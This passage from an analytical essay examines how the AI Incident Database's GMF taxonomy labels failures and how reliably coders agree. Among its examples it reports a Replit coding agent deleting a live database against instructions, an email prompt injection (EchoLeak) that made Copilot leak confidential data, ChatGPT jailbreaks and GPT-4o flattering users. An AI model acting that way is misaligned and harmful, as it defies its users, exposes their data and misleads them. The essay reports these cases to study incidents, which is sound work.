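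Risk Checklists had only 188 coded incidents, so it would have missed most of the database, and the gap grew with every new incident. Kornilova and colleagues describe a method that could replace part of it without human labels. Trustible, an AI governance company that sponsors the database and employs Kornilova, uses a language model to read each incident and write a short statement of the system's purpose, as its developer might have written it before release. The model writes a similar statement for each AI system in a company's inventory. Software then converts the statements into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning and looks for pairs that are close together.

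This keeps GMF's idea of starting from a system's purpose but drops its fixed labels. That helps with a broad category like "Chatbot", because a company with a medical chatbot can find incidents about medical advice and skip the ones about racist tweets. Kornilova and colleagues argue that a system's purpose is more revealing than its technology. In their example, an incident in which a code-completion tool reproduced unlicensed code would be a useful warning for a company building the same kind of tool on a different model.

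A statement of purpose doesn't explain why a system failed. The company with the coding tool learns that a similar product reproduced unlicensed code, but not whether the cause was the training data or a missing filter. According to the post, the language model can also misdescribe a system's purpose, and the post includes no test of how often the matches are useful. Matching incidents by purpose and then showing any GMF failure labels they have, with the snippets and comments, might work better than either method alone.

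For that to help, far more incidents would need failure labels. The AI Incident Database's taxonomy policy of May 2025 favours fully applied taxonomies, which suggests that the project had learned this lesson. The policy also favours creators who will maintain their taxonomies, for example by clarifying ambiguous categories. It asks for a manageable number of categories, definitions clear enough to settle disputes, a machine-readable format and a unique identifier for each category.

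GMF would do well on some of these points if someone proposed it today. Its designers had the expertise, documented their method and published it at a workshop. It would do badly on coverage and continued application, and the missing label definitions would count against it. However, the policy applies to new taxonomies and mostly states preferences, so it gives no reason to remove an existing one. In September 2026, the AI Incident Database still listed GMF as one of three applied taxonomies.

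## Where coders disagree and how to measure it

Nobody seems to have published a measure of agreement between GMF coders. Pittaras and McGregor wanted a minimum level of agreement for a later, research-grade release of the data, but they do not report having two people code the same incident independently. For now, outsiders can only predict where GMF coders would disagree, using the scheme's design and the results of similar exercises with other schemes.

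### Four decisions that can divide coders

In 2025, an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies this mainly as a failure of robustness and reliability. But it treats the model's error as ordinary and attributes the severity to the procedure, which didn't require anyone to confirm the alarm before the police responded.

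Two GMF coders could disagree about whether this failure was technical at all. One might label the detector's mistake as a technical failure, while the other might reason that every detector raises some false alarms, blame the procedure and leave the failure fields empty. The project had not settled how to make this distinction by 2024, when Paeth and colleagues mentioned an ongoing discussion of how to recognise non-technical causes.

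Coders who agree that the failure was technical still have to choose among overlapping labels. The developers may have had too few pictures of crumpled bags ("Limited Dataset") or made the alarm too sensitive ("Tuning Issues"). "Generalization Failure" would also fit, since the detector handled an unfamiliar object badly.

Coders are also likely to disagree about whether to choose "known" or "potential". If both coders are 90% sure of "Generalization Failure", one may call that almost certain and the other may not. Because GMF's two definitions of "potential" differ, a coder who is 45% sure of "Tuning Issues" could include it or leave it out.

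Coders may also differ in how many labels they give, and GMF sets no limit. Some will stop at the best explanation, while others will list everything plausible. The average number of labels for the first batch doesn't show whether individual coders gave similar numbers.

An early disagreement can also lead to later ones, because coders who choose different goal labels will find different past incidents to compare.

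### Scoring the labels on one incident

The Jaccard index suits open tagging because it compares two sets of labels without needing a fixed list. It is the number of labels that both coders chose, divided by the number of different labels they used between them:

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Suppose two coders each give the weapons detector three failure labels. Both choose "Generalization Failure" and "Limited Dataset", but one adds "Tuning Issues" and the other "Distributional Bias". They share two of the four labels used, so the index is 2/4 = 0.5. A study would calculate this for every incident and average the results.

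Coders can get a low score without contradicting each other. The YouTube Kids record has eight failure labels, three of them known. If a second coder gave only those three, the index would be 3/8, or about 0.38, even though the first coder had also chosen all three. Dividing the number of shared labels by the size of the smaller set gives 3/3 = 1. Reporting both numbers would show that the coders differed only in how many labels they gave.

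*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) used a language model to label what companies disclose about AI in their annual reports. The average Jaccard index between the model's labels and the reference labels was 0.73 for broad types of mention, but only 0.33 for ten categories of risk. A manual check suggested that much of the gap arose because the model gave more labels than the human annotator, and that many of the extra labels were valid.

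The Jaccard index also does not correct for chance agreement. If two coders each pick three labels at random from a list of 20, they will score about 0.09 on average. With only six labels to choose from, they will score about 0.37. A score of 0.5 is therefore stronger evidence of real agreement when the list is long, but less so if coders mostly use a few of the labels.

Anyone scoring GMF this way would need to decide in advance which names mean the same thing, since "Limited Dataset" and "Limited Training Data" would otherwise count as a disagreement. They would also need to decide how to handle cases where both coders leave the failure fields empty, which makes the index 0/0. Counting these cases as perfect agreement would raise the average in a sample full of scams and deepfakes, but dropping them would discard real agreement that nothing technical had failed. It would be better to score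 separately whether coders agree that there was a technical failure.

### Scoring one label across many incidents

An average Jaccard index doesn't show which labels cause the trouble. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, can do this for one label at a time. Suppose two coders go through 100 incidents and decide whether "Concept Drift" applies to each:

| | Second coder applies it | Second coder does not |
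|---|---|---|
| First coder applies it | 5 | 5 |
| First coder does not | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 incidents, so their raw agreement is 0.90. But each of them applies the label to only 10% of incidents, so they would often agree by chance that it doesn't apply. The expected chance agreement is 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.82. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

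κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Raw agreement can be misleading for rare labels. If the two coders had each applied "Concept Drift" to ten incidents but never to the same one, they would still have agreed on 80 of the 100. Kappa would be about −0.11, which is slightly worse than chance.

The difference between percent agreement and kappa is smaller for common labels but can still be large. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) compared a language model's judgements with one person's on whether 100 AI incidents involved relying too much on AI. The model and the person each labelled 37 incidents as overreliance. They agreed on 78% of the incidents, but kappa was only 0.53.

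Agreement on "known" versus "potential" should be scored separately from agreement on labels. Suppose both coders of the weapons detector mark "Generalization Failure" as known, but one marks "Limited Dataset" as known and the other as potential. If labels with different modifiers count as different labels, the coders share one label out of five, and the index falls from 0.5 to 0.2. That number mixes disagreement about causes with disagreement about confidence. It is clearer to ignore the modifiers when comparing labels, then check how often the coders gave a shared label the same modifier. They did so for one of the two shared labels in this example.

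Kappa can also measure agreement on the modifiers if the coders share enough labels. For example, two coders who share 100 labels might both mark 50 as known and 20 as potential, but disagree on the other 30, with each coder marking 15 of those as known. They agree on 70% of the labels. Each coder marks 65% as known, so chance agreement is about 55% and kappa is 0.34.

### What better definitions can do

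CSET's experience with its harm taxonomy suggests that written definitions would help GMF's coders but would not make them all agree. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), which draws on a year of annotating about 100 AIID incidents, separates tangible from intangible harm partly because different people identify tangible harm more consistently. Anyone can verify a broken arm, but reasonable people may disagree about whether a violent video harmed the child who watched it.

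CSET repeatedly refined its definitions, examples and procedures. According to Paeth and colleagues, this reduced the variation between annotators but did not remove it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences. They do not give a figure. Outsiders usually can't observe GMF's technical causes, as with intangible harms, so coders would probably still disagree about some causes even with good definitions. Cultural background should matter less for classifying a cause as "Underfitting" than for judging harm, but differences in technical training may matter more.

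It may be possible to calculate an agreement figure for CSET, because the AI Incident Database stores each annotator's classifications separately, as on its *CSETv1_Annotator-3* page. Kappa would suit the field that records whether the technology can be "directly and clearly linked" to the adverse outcome (yes, no or maybe), and the Jaccard index would suit the field that lists the AI tools and methods in free text. However, CSET warns in its instructions that annotators will probably lack the information for the methods field and should then enter "unclear", so two annotators could agree perfectly because neither knew the answer. Colleagues also review the classifications before publication, so the stored versions may agree more than the original ones did.

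Anyone who tries this should check which taxonomy a page covers. The AI Incident Database's French page for another CSET annotator opens with GMF's description and lists Pittaras and McGregor as maintainers, but its fields are CSET's, so counts from that page do not describe GMF.

*FAIL* (Anandayuvaraj, Tewari and colleagues, 2024) reports how often two coders agreed before and after they revised their definitions. The team was building a system to analyse software failures in the news, and two students first coded some failures by hand. The students answered multiple-choice questions, such as whether a fault lay in hardware or software, and revised the definitions when they disagreed. They agreed on between 44% and 59% of answers in the first five rounds, 90% in the sixth, and 81% on the final set of 31 incidents.

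The sixth round covered only three incidents, so part of the jump may be luck, and none of these percentages is corrected for chance agreement. Still, the final result is much better than the early ones, which is encouraging for GMF. But the students were refining a fixed set of options. With open tagging, every new label would need its own definition and some testing.

### Agreement about causes in news reports

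The students also listed the facts in each news story without choosing from fixed options, which is closer to what GMF's coders do when they mark passages. Anandayuvaraj and colleagues took the facts the students agreed on after discussion and calculated what share both had originally found. That share was 100% for when the failure happened, 58% for software causes and 40% for non-software causes, such as poor management.

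The 58% is more relevant to GMF than the 40%, because GMF asks for technical causes. That figure probably overestimates how well GMF's coders would do, because the students only had to find causes in the text, while GMF's coders often have to infer them. But GMF's first coders had far more training than the students, one of whom was an undergraduate. Causes were not unusually hard, since the students overlapped on only 54% of the facts about impacts. This suggests that the open format was part of the problem.

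Jiao and colleagues found a similarly small gap in agreement between harms and causes. They coded 1,331 incidents involving children and measured agreement on a random 150 with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa. Alpha was 0.73 for harms and 0.67 for failure modes. By convention, values above 0.80 support firm conclusions and values between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative ones, so Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about failures as provisional.

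Their coders had to choose one main failure for each incident, even when several causes contributed, so they didn't have to decide how many labels to give. They agreed least on distinctions such as improper versus malicious use, which GMF's failure labels don't make. GMF's coders might therefore agree more on the causes within its scope, though they would still have to decide which incidents are within it.

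The exercise that used the most AIID incidents is in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025). Two of the researchers assigned each of 874 incidents one or more of eight failure categories, which the team had derived from interviews with developers. They reached a kappa of 0.71 after two rounds of 50 incidents, with a discussion after each round. So two people can agree fairly well about failures in this database, even when they can give an incident several labels.

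However, their categories are much broader than GMF's. Half of the incidents fell under model reliability and robustness, which a coder can often recognise from the outcome alone. Only four fell under problems with initial training data, which outsiders rarely see. One overall kappa could therefore hide poor agreement on the kind of cause GMF is meant to find.

Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) come closest to GMF's method in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*. They designed a taxonomy for AI security incidents, and three of them used open tags to code five incidents. Their agreement, measured by the Jaccard index, ranged from 0.65 to 0.78, averaging 0.71. That is a good result for open tags, and McGregor's involvement makes the study a natural comparison with GMF. But five incidents are very few, and the coders had helped to write the scheme, so they had probably discussed what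 its terms meant. The taxonomy also includes simpler details, such as the date and the type of model, which may have raised the score.

The three coders disagreed most about harm, a subject in which two of them had much less background than the third. Similar disagreements could arise if people from philosophy, governance and other fields join GMF, as planned. They might notice causes that engineers miss, but a study would need to separate useful differences of perspective from mistakes about technical terms.

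Agreement can be much higher in better conditions. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers used a written rulebook to sort 156 failures of services that run AI models into four root causes. A second labelling of 31 incidents gave a kappa of 0.89. Unlike GMF's coders, these engineers had only four options and presumably had internal records, so the study doesn't show which advantage mattered more.

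### People and language models

A language model can code every incident in the database, but someone still has to check whether its answers match an expert's. Mylius made an early attempt with spot checks, which suggested that roughly 20% of incidents may have had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. He found more differences in qualitative categories of harm than in countable ones, such as financial loss. He traced some of the widest gaps to sparse or inconsistent reports.

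The 20% figure for severity ratings can't be used as an error rate for GMF labels. A severity rating can be nearly right, but a coder either lists a label such as "Concept Drift" or doesn't. Mylius also gives no sample size, and he treated the human rating as the standard without measuring how often two humans would differ.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) filled that gap with a small pilot. Two experts independently coded ten incidents under the tracker's five schemes, using only the raw reports. Their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when ratings are close, was only 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the level of risk under the EU's AI Act. Some of the differences that Mylius found may therefore reflect how hard severity is to judge rather than mistakes by the model.

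The experts then agreed on a consensus answer for each incident, and MIT compared eight language models' answers with it. On all five schemes, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the consensus at least as closely as the two experts had agreed with each other, after MIT clarified its instructions for the EU risk levels. MIT used the same ten incidents to make those clarifications, so the result may be too favourable. MIT plans to test the tracker on incidents it has held back.

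The comparison can also make the model look better than the experts when it is only as accurate as they are. Suppose two experts each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will agree with each other only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If their discussion always produces the right answer, a model that is also right 80% of the time will match their consensus 80% of the time and seem to beat the human baseline of 68%. MIT could avoid this by also comparing the model with each expert's original answers.

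Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, compared how well people agreed with each other and with a language model on whether incidents matched a specific description, such as an autonomous vehicle causing injury or property damage. Average kappa between pairs of people was 0.56 for the vehicle question and 0.68 for one about chatbots and self-harm. Between the model and the people, it was 0.69 and 0.81. Only three people rated the vehicle incidents and four the chatbot ones, and a suspiciously perfect match between the model and one person may have raised the model's chatbot figure. Even so, agreement between people was low for questions that seem much more factual than why a model failed.

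None of these tests covers technical causes in GMF's sense. MIT's tracker now lists possible causes that the model identifies for each incident, but the pilot did not include them. The pilot did include MIT's "Causal Taxonomy", which doesn't record technical mechanisms, so a good score on it is weak evidence that a model could tell limited data from poor tuning.

### A study that would settle the matter

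Four people with machine learning training, none of them involved in creating GMF, could independently code the same 200 incidents. About 50 should come from the incidents that MIT attributes to malicious actors, to test whether coders agree on when a failure is technical. The other 150 should be a random sample from the rest of the database, because the incidents that already have GMF labels include too many involving cars and face recognition systems. All four should work from the same fixed set of reports.

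For each incident, they would answer four questions separately:

1. Did something technical fail? The options would be yes, no and cannot tell.
2. Which failure labels apply?
3. How likely is each label to be correct, as a percentage?
4. Which label matters most?

The percentages would show whether two coders who chose different modifiers held different beliefs. The last question would show whether a coder who assigned one label and a coder who assigned five agree on the main cause.

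To test how definitions affect agreement, all four coders could label the first 50 incidents using only the names of the labels. Two of them would then receive written definitions with examples for the remaining 150, while the other two continued with only the names. Comparing each pair's agreement on the first 50 incidents would show whether one pair had agreed more from the start.

Coders should not see any existing GMF labels until they have submitted their own. They could then look at the labels on similar incidents and revise their answers. Comparing their original and revised labels would measure how much GMF's pool of past incidents influences coders.

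Seeing models' labels could have a large effect on a reviewer's decisions. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, a study of security incidents, reports that one reviewer's blind labels differed from the consensus of several models 75% of the time. The reviewer's final decisions overrode that consensus in only 553 of 1,200 cases, or 46%. If both figures cover the same cases, the reviewer accepted the models' answer in roughly 350 cases of initial disagreement. The models may have corrected the reviewer's mistakes or merely swayed the reviewer, and investigating which happened requires a record of the blind labels.

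The researchers would calculate kappa for the first question, the Jaccard index for the sets of labels and a separate score for the modifiers. They should also calculate kappa for individual labels, but only common ones. In the "Concept Drift" example, 100 incidents gave a kappa of 0.44, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.8. Doubling the sample would narrow the interval only to about 0.2 to 0.7. If a label applied to half of the incidents and raw agreement were also 90%, 200 incidents would give a kappa of 0.80 and an interval of about 0.7 to 0.9.

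Pittaras and McGregor's estimates of coding time imply that 800 codings would take about 40 hours if suitable labels always existed and up to 400 hours if every incident needed new ones. Anandayuvaraj and colleagues spent about 320 hours on their hand-coded data, so the workload is realistic for a small research team.

Coders can also agree on a wrong cause, so the sample should include some incidents that investigators later explained.

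Each kind of disagreement would need a different fix. If coders often chose different labels of the same kind, such as "Limited Dataset" and "Distributional Bias", GMF would need sharper definitions or a broader label that covers both. If they gave similar percentages but different modifiers, publishing a numerical threshold for "known" would be enough. If they could not agree on whether anything technical had failed, GMF would first need a clear rule for which incidents to code.

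## Incidents that the failure labels do not fit

The AI Incident Database has an entry for deepfakes and other AI-generated disinformation in Turkey's 2023 presidential election. The people who made this material wanted convincing fakes, and the software presumably produced them. A GMF coder will probably find no technical cause of the harm, because the software did what its developers built it to do.

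### Harm without a technical failure

Paeth and colleagues report this as a problem with GMF's scope. Besides malicious uses such as deepfakes, they mention harms to society as a whole. In 2020, for example, YouTube's recommendation algorithm allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the election than to people who didn't. It is hard to identify any one viewer who was harmed, and an algorithm that recommends videos people are likely to watch is working as intended.

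GMF may fit the YouTube case better than Paeth and colleagues suggest. Pittaras and McGregor count a wrong specification as a technical cause, and their coders have used the label "Misaligned Objective". A coder could apply that label if YouTube had told the algorithm to maximise viewing time. It wouldn't fit a face-swapping program, which does exactly what its developers specified.

Paeth and colleagues reply that coders need not apply GMF to incidents without a technical failure. This is sensible for any single incident, because a coder who had to fill in the failure field might invent a fault. The existing labels make that easy. "Misinformation Generation Hazard", for example, would apply to almost any deepfake program, but an engineer couldn't remove that hazard without removing the product, just as one couldn't remove the cutting hazard from a kitchen knife.

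If coders skip incidents that involve no technical failure, the coded incidents no longer represent the database. Suppose 45 of 100 incidents involve a technical failure, and 30 of those 45 are generalization failures. "Generalization Failure" will then apply to 67% of coded incidents but only 30% of the database. Someone who studied only the coded incidents would also conclude that AI always does harm by malfunctioning, and might recommend better testing for problems that testing can't solve.

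Coders also need a rule for which incidents to skip. The project was still discussing this in 2024 on GitHub, where it develops its software (issue 2704).

### How much of the database this affects

The best estimate for the database as a whole comes from *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025). CSET had already annotated more than 200 of the database's incidents for its harm taxonomy, and Hoffmann identified six mechanisms from repeated patterns in how those incidents led to harm. Because CSET had not chosen the incidents at random, Hoffmann then tested the mechanisms on a random sample of 200 incidents, allowing more than one mechanism per incident.

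The examples in the table are Hoffmann's. The last column is a judgement based on GMF's definitions and is not part of Hoffmann's work.

| Mechanism | Example | Do GMF's failure labels fit? |
|---|---|---|
| AI failure | An Arkansas algorithm mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy when it allocated home care | Yes |
| Attack on an AI system | Users wrote prompts that got ChatGPT past its safeguards | Usually, as the weakness that the attackers exploited |
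| Failure of human oversight | Reviewers trusted voice recognition software that had flagged 97% of English test recordings as suspicious | Partly, since the software failed but so did the reviewers |
| Integration harm | Starbucks' scheduling algorithm gave staff unpredictable hours | Only if a badly chosen objective counts as technical |
| AI misuse | Users of the forum 4chan made hateful imitations of celebrities with ElevenLabs' voice software | Rarely, mainly where safeguards failed |
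| Harm by design | "Nudify" apps make sexual images of people without their consent | No |

Hoffmann defines AI failures broadly, as errors, malfunctions, declining performance and biased output. Such failures contributed to 89 of the 200 incidents. The other 111, or about 56%, involved no AI failure. Given the sample size, the true share for the database was probably between 49% and 62%.

Some of the 111 incidents are still within GMF's scope, such as attacks that exploited a technical weakness, so GMF's failure labels probably fit somewhat more than 45% of the database. Hoffmann does not report how far a second annotator would have agreed, and some cases are open to dispute. For example, one annotator might skip the celebrity imitations as pure misuse, while another might think ElevenLabs should have blocked them and choose "Unsafe Exposure or Access".

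In 48 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary system or built one to do harm, because outsiders rarely know which model was involved. So classifying an incident can require technical information even when the scheme leaves out technical causes.

Hoffmann's mechanisms and GMF would work well together. Identifying the mechanism shows whether there is a technical failure to explain, and is much quicker than finding the cause. But "AI failure" covers incidents as different as a biased sentencing tool and a car crash, and GMF's labels could separate the 89 incidents into groups that an engineer can use.

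The misfit is probably larger for generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) covers 499 generative AI incidents from the AIID and a similar collection, AIAAIC. Two of the researchers practised on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently and resolved every disagreement through discussion. They could assign more than one of 14 "failure modes" to each incident.

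| Stage at which the failure arose | Incidents | Share of 499 | Most common failure mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | 60% | Malicious use (198) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | 24% | Hallucination, meaning false statements presented as fact (56) |
| Design | 112 | 22% | Problematic data collection and use (86) |
| Release | 9 | 2% | Unanticipated use (6) |

The four counts add up to 540, 41 more than the 499 incidents. If every incident has at least one failure mode, at most 41 incidents can involve more than one stage, so at least 260 (52%) have only use-related failures. Many of these are deepfakes, such as impersonations of executives to defraud their companies. Another 80 incidents involve AI use that people had not disclosed or did not welcome, such as students cheating on their work.

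Incidents with failures at more than one stage are also hard to label with GMF. In several court cases, someone submitted false information that an AI system had made up. Li and colleagues coded both the hallucination and the user's failure to check it, because the harm required both, but GMF's failure labels cover only the hallucination.

These figures describe only published incidents. Li and colleagues expect journalists to over-report deepfakes, while companies have little reason to publish problems they find during development. They wrote in a preprint that use-related issues caused most of the incidents, but in the published version they claim only an association and call their analysis "strictly correlative".

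The 60% figure also doesn't apply to older kinds of AI. Li and colleagues contrast their result with a 2024 analysis by Velázquez and colleagues, which covered 639 incidents involving many types of system and found that most harms were not malicious. MIT's figures on malicious actors suggest that generative AI accounts for a growing share of new incidents. If so, GMF's failure labels will fit a smaller part of the database over time.

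### Incidents that last for years

Even when a technical fault did contribute to an incident, coders may struggle to say which system had it. Paeth and colleagues point out that in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, it is unclear when the authorities began using the discriminatory algorithm in their decisions. It is just as hard to say when the harm ended, because many of the accused families' children went into foster care. A coder therefore doesn't know which years or software versions to cover.

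Disinformation campaigns are even harder to label. The database has single entries for long-running operations, such as Russia's use of AI to weaken Western support for Ukraine. The people behind these campaigns keep adapting and can switch to a better model whenever one appears. Paeth and colleagues expect the goal label to stay correct through most such changes, but the method and failure labels may not.

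GMF's coders have to give each incident one set of labels, even if it involved more than one program. Suppose a campaign used one program in 2022 and another in 2025, and a coder lists three methods and four failures. That makes 12 possible pairs of a method and a failure, and the record doesn't show which pairs occurred in the same program. This is a serious loss because GMF's designers wanted to help developers connect failures with the methods behind them.

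Editors can sometimes avoid the problem by splitting an incident. They gave a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, its own entry because there was enough reporting on that one event. But journalists often merge many events into a single story and leave out the details editors need to separate them.

Letting coders attach a time period to each label would be easier. Sidhu and colleagues, citing GMF for the idea, suggest that people who report incidents could mark dates as known, estimated or unknown. Coders could mark the dates of labels in the same way. They could then write that a fault was present in 2022, probably until a new version in 2023, without claiming to know the exact day.

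### The Luda chatbot and the case for internal records

The most direct criticism of GMF appears in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, which argues that public reports contain too little detail to distinguish one cause from another. Its example is Luda, a chatbot whose offensive remarks about minorities GMF's coders attributed to "distributional bias". The South Korean company Scatter Lab launched Luda in December 2020 with the personality of a 20-year-old student. According to press coverage on the AI Incident Database's *Incident 106* page, Luda told one user that it "really hates" lesbians, and Scatter Lab suspended it within weeks.

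The criticism leaves out most of the incident's record. A test copy of its page, *Incident 106*, lists six known failures: "Adversarial Data", "Distributional Bias", "Unauthorized Data", "Inadequate Anonymization", "Inappropriate Training Content" and "Unsafe Exposure or Access". Good public evidence supports the labels about unauthorized data and anonymization, because South Korea's data protection authority fined Scatter Lab over a massive leak of personal information during the chatbot's development.

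However, a privacy breach doesn't explain the slurs, and the remaining labels suggest two different explanations. Users may have taught Luda to insult people ("Adversarial Data"), or it may have learned the insults from its original training text ("Inappropriate Training Content"). Scatter Lab could address the first problem by not letting the chatbot learn from users, and the second by cleaning the text. Both may have contributed, but the coder marked both as "known" and listed nothing as "potential". The only GMF snippet on the incident's page is a line from the Korea Herald about people harassing Luda and teaching it hate speech. It would be reasonable evidence for "Adversarial Data", but the coder linked it to the goal label "Chatbot".

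So the coder considered more causes than the criticism implies, but the public record still doesn't show how much each one mattered. Luda's conversation logs could have helped a lot by showing when it started using slurs. If it used them from the first day, before users could teach it any, the training text would be the more likely source.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers keep such records and share them with investigators. AI agents carry out tasks by taking actions such as browsing websites or running code. Developers would log all of an agent's inputs and outputs, including its written reasoning. They would also document each version of the system, what changed between versions, and the tools the agent used.

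The paper shows why this matters with EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Outsiders can tell from the public advisories what happened but not why the model complied. It may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's, or it may have done so and followed the hidden ones anyway. A GMF coder could reasonably apply "Lack of Adversarial Robustness" in both cases, although Microsoft might need a different fix for each.

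Better records would improve GMF's labels, but few of them are likely to reach the database. The paper acknowledges that there is no secure system for sharing them, that privacy law limits what companies can disclose, and that companies would mostly have to cooperate voluntarily. Some records are also deleted quickly. In 2025, Anthropic stored users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, though it could keep them for up to two years if someone had violated its policies. Without such records, a coder can still apply GMF to any incident that reached the press, including those from before anyone kept logs, and can compare incidents across companies. In comparing reporting arrangements, the paper lists this as an advantage of public databases over developers' private ones.

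Investigators with full access would still need a way to record uncertainty. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made it too flattering. OpenAI had all its own records, but could say only that several changes combined "may have played a part". In GMF's terms, those causes would be potential rather than known.

### How method labels age

Sidhu and colleagues warn about categories that put most new incidents under "other", which is mainly a problem for closed lists. GMF's coders can add labels, but a label becomes less useful for narrowing a search when it applies to too many incidents. Most current chatbots use transformers, as do many systems for translation and images. If "Transformer" applied to half of the database's incidents, filtering by it would halve the results. If it applied to 95%, the filter would remove only one incident in twenty. The label also doesn't distinguish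 a chatbot that only answers questions from an agent that can spend its user's money, although the two can fail in very different ways.

Coders could solve this with more specific labels, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that continual revision makes it harder to compare incidents over time. The effect depends on the revision. Adding a label for a new technique barely affects comparisons, because older systems can't have used it. Splitting "Transformer" into several labels causes more trouble, because someone would have to reread every incident with that label, and the news reports might not have enough detail to show which new label applies.

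Failure labels should stay applicable longer than method labels. "Distributional Bias" can describe an old credit-scoring formula as well as a current language model, because both are built from examples that may be skewed. A researcher comparing incidents from different decades should therefore rely more on failure labels than on method labels. However, failure labels are the hardest for coders to confirm, so the comparison would be more consistent over time but not necessarily more accurate.

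### Required fields for AI agents

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of the scope problem by covering fewer kinds of event. The registry, AIR, includes failures and security flaws in AI agents and related systems, but excludes deepfakes, disputes over training data and audits of biased output. The researchers searched 17 types of source, found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates, which left 487 records.

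AIR's fields describe how an agent's failure unfolded, including what triggered it, how much the agent did without approval, which safeguards were in place and whether anyone suffered real harm. In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. Kumar and colleagues code the agent as "semi-autonomous" because a user had given it the task but did not approve each command.

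GMF has no field for an agent's permissions. A coder could file the deletion under "Code Generation" and "Transformer" and miss that the agent was able to delete the database without approval. Open tagging would let the coder add a label such as "Excessive Permissions", but the scheme doesn't prompt coders to check for this.

Required fields encourage coders to look for such facts, but the sources often don't contain them. In 390 of AIR's 487 records (80%), the sources don't show how the safeguards performed, and tool access is marked unknown in every record. AIR depends on public disclosures just as GMF does, so it has not solved the problem that *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes. Its advantage is that coders must mark missing facts as missing, which makes the gaps visible.

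Kumar and colleagues also match their records to a list of agent risks from OWASP, a software security organisation, and mark the 36 records that the list does not cover as "out of scope". GMF's maintainers could add the same mark with little effort. Researchers could then tell a deepfake that a coder had considered and excluded from an incident that nobody had reviewed yet. They could also calculate how often technical failures occur in the whole database, so skipping incidents would be much less of a problem.

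In 92 AIR records, the failure happened without any attacker, and 87 of these involved real harm. Yet all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a test of agent security, depend on an attacker's instructions. Kumar and colleagues do not treat their counts as failure rates, and they disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. A second reviewer checked every record but could see the existing labels, so, as with GMF, nobody knows how often independent coders would agree.

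When the sources don't give a fact, AIR's coders record it as unknown, whereas GMF's coders can make an educated guess, mark it as potential and explain it. For the Replit deletion, a GMF coder might suggest that the agent had lost track of the instruction during a long session, or that its training had rewarded finishing tasks more than stopping. Neither explanation is established, but an engineer could test both. AIR's record is safer for someone who wants to know only what the sources support, but an engineer deciding what to test next would probably learn more from GMF's guesses, if the coder explained them.
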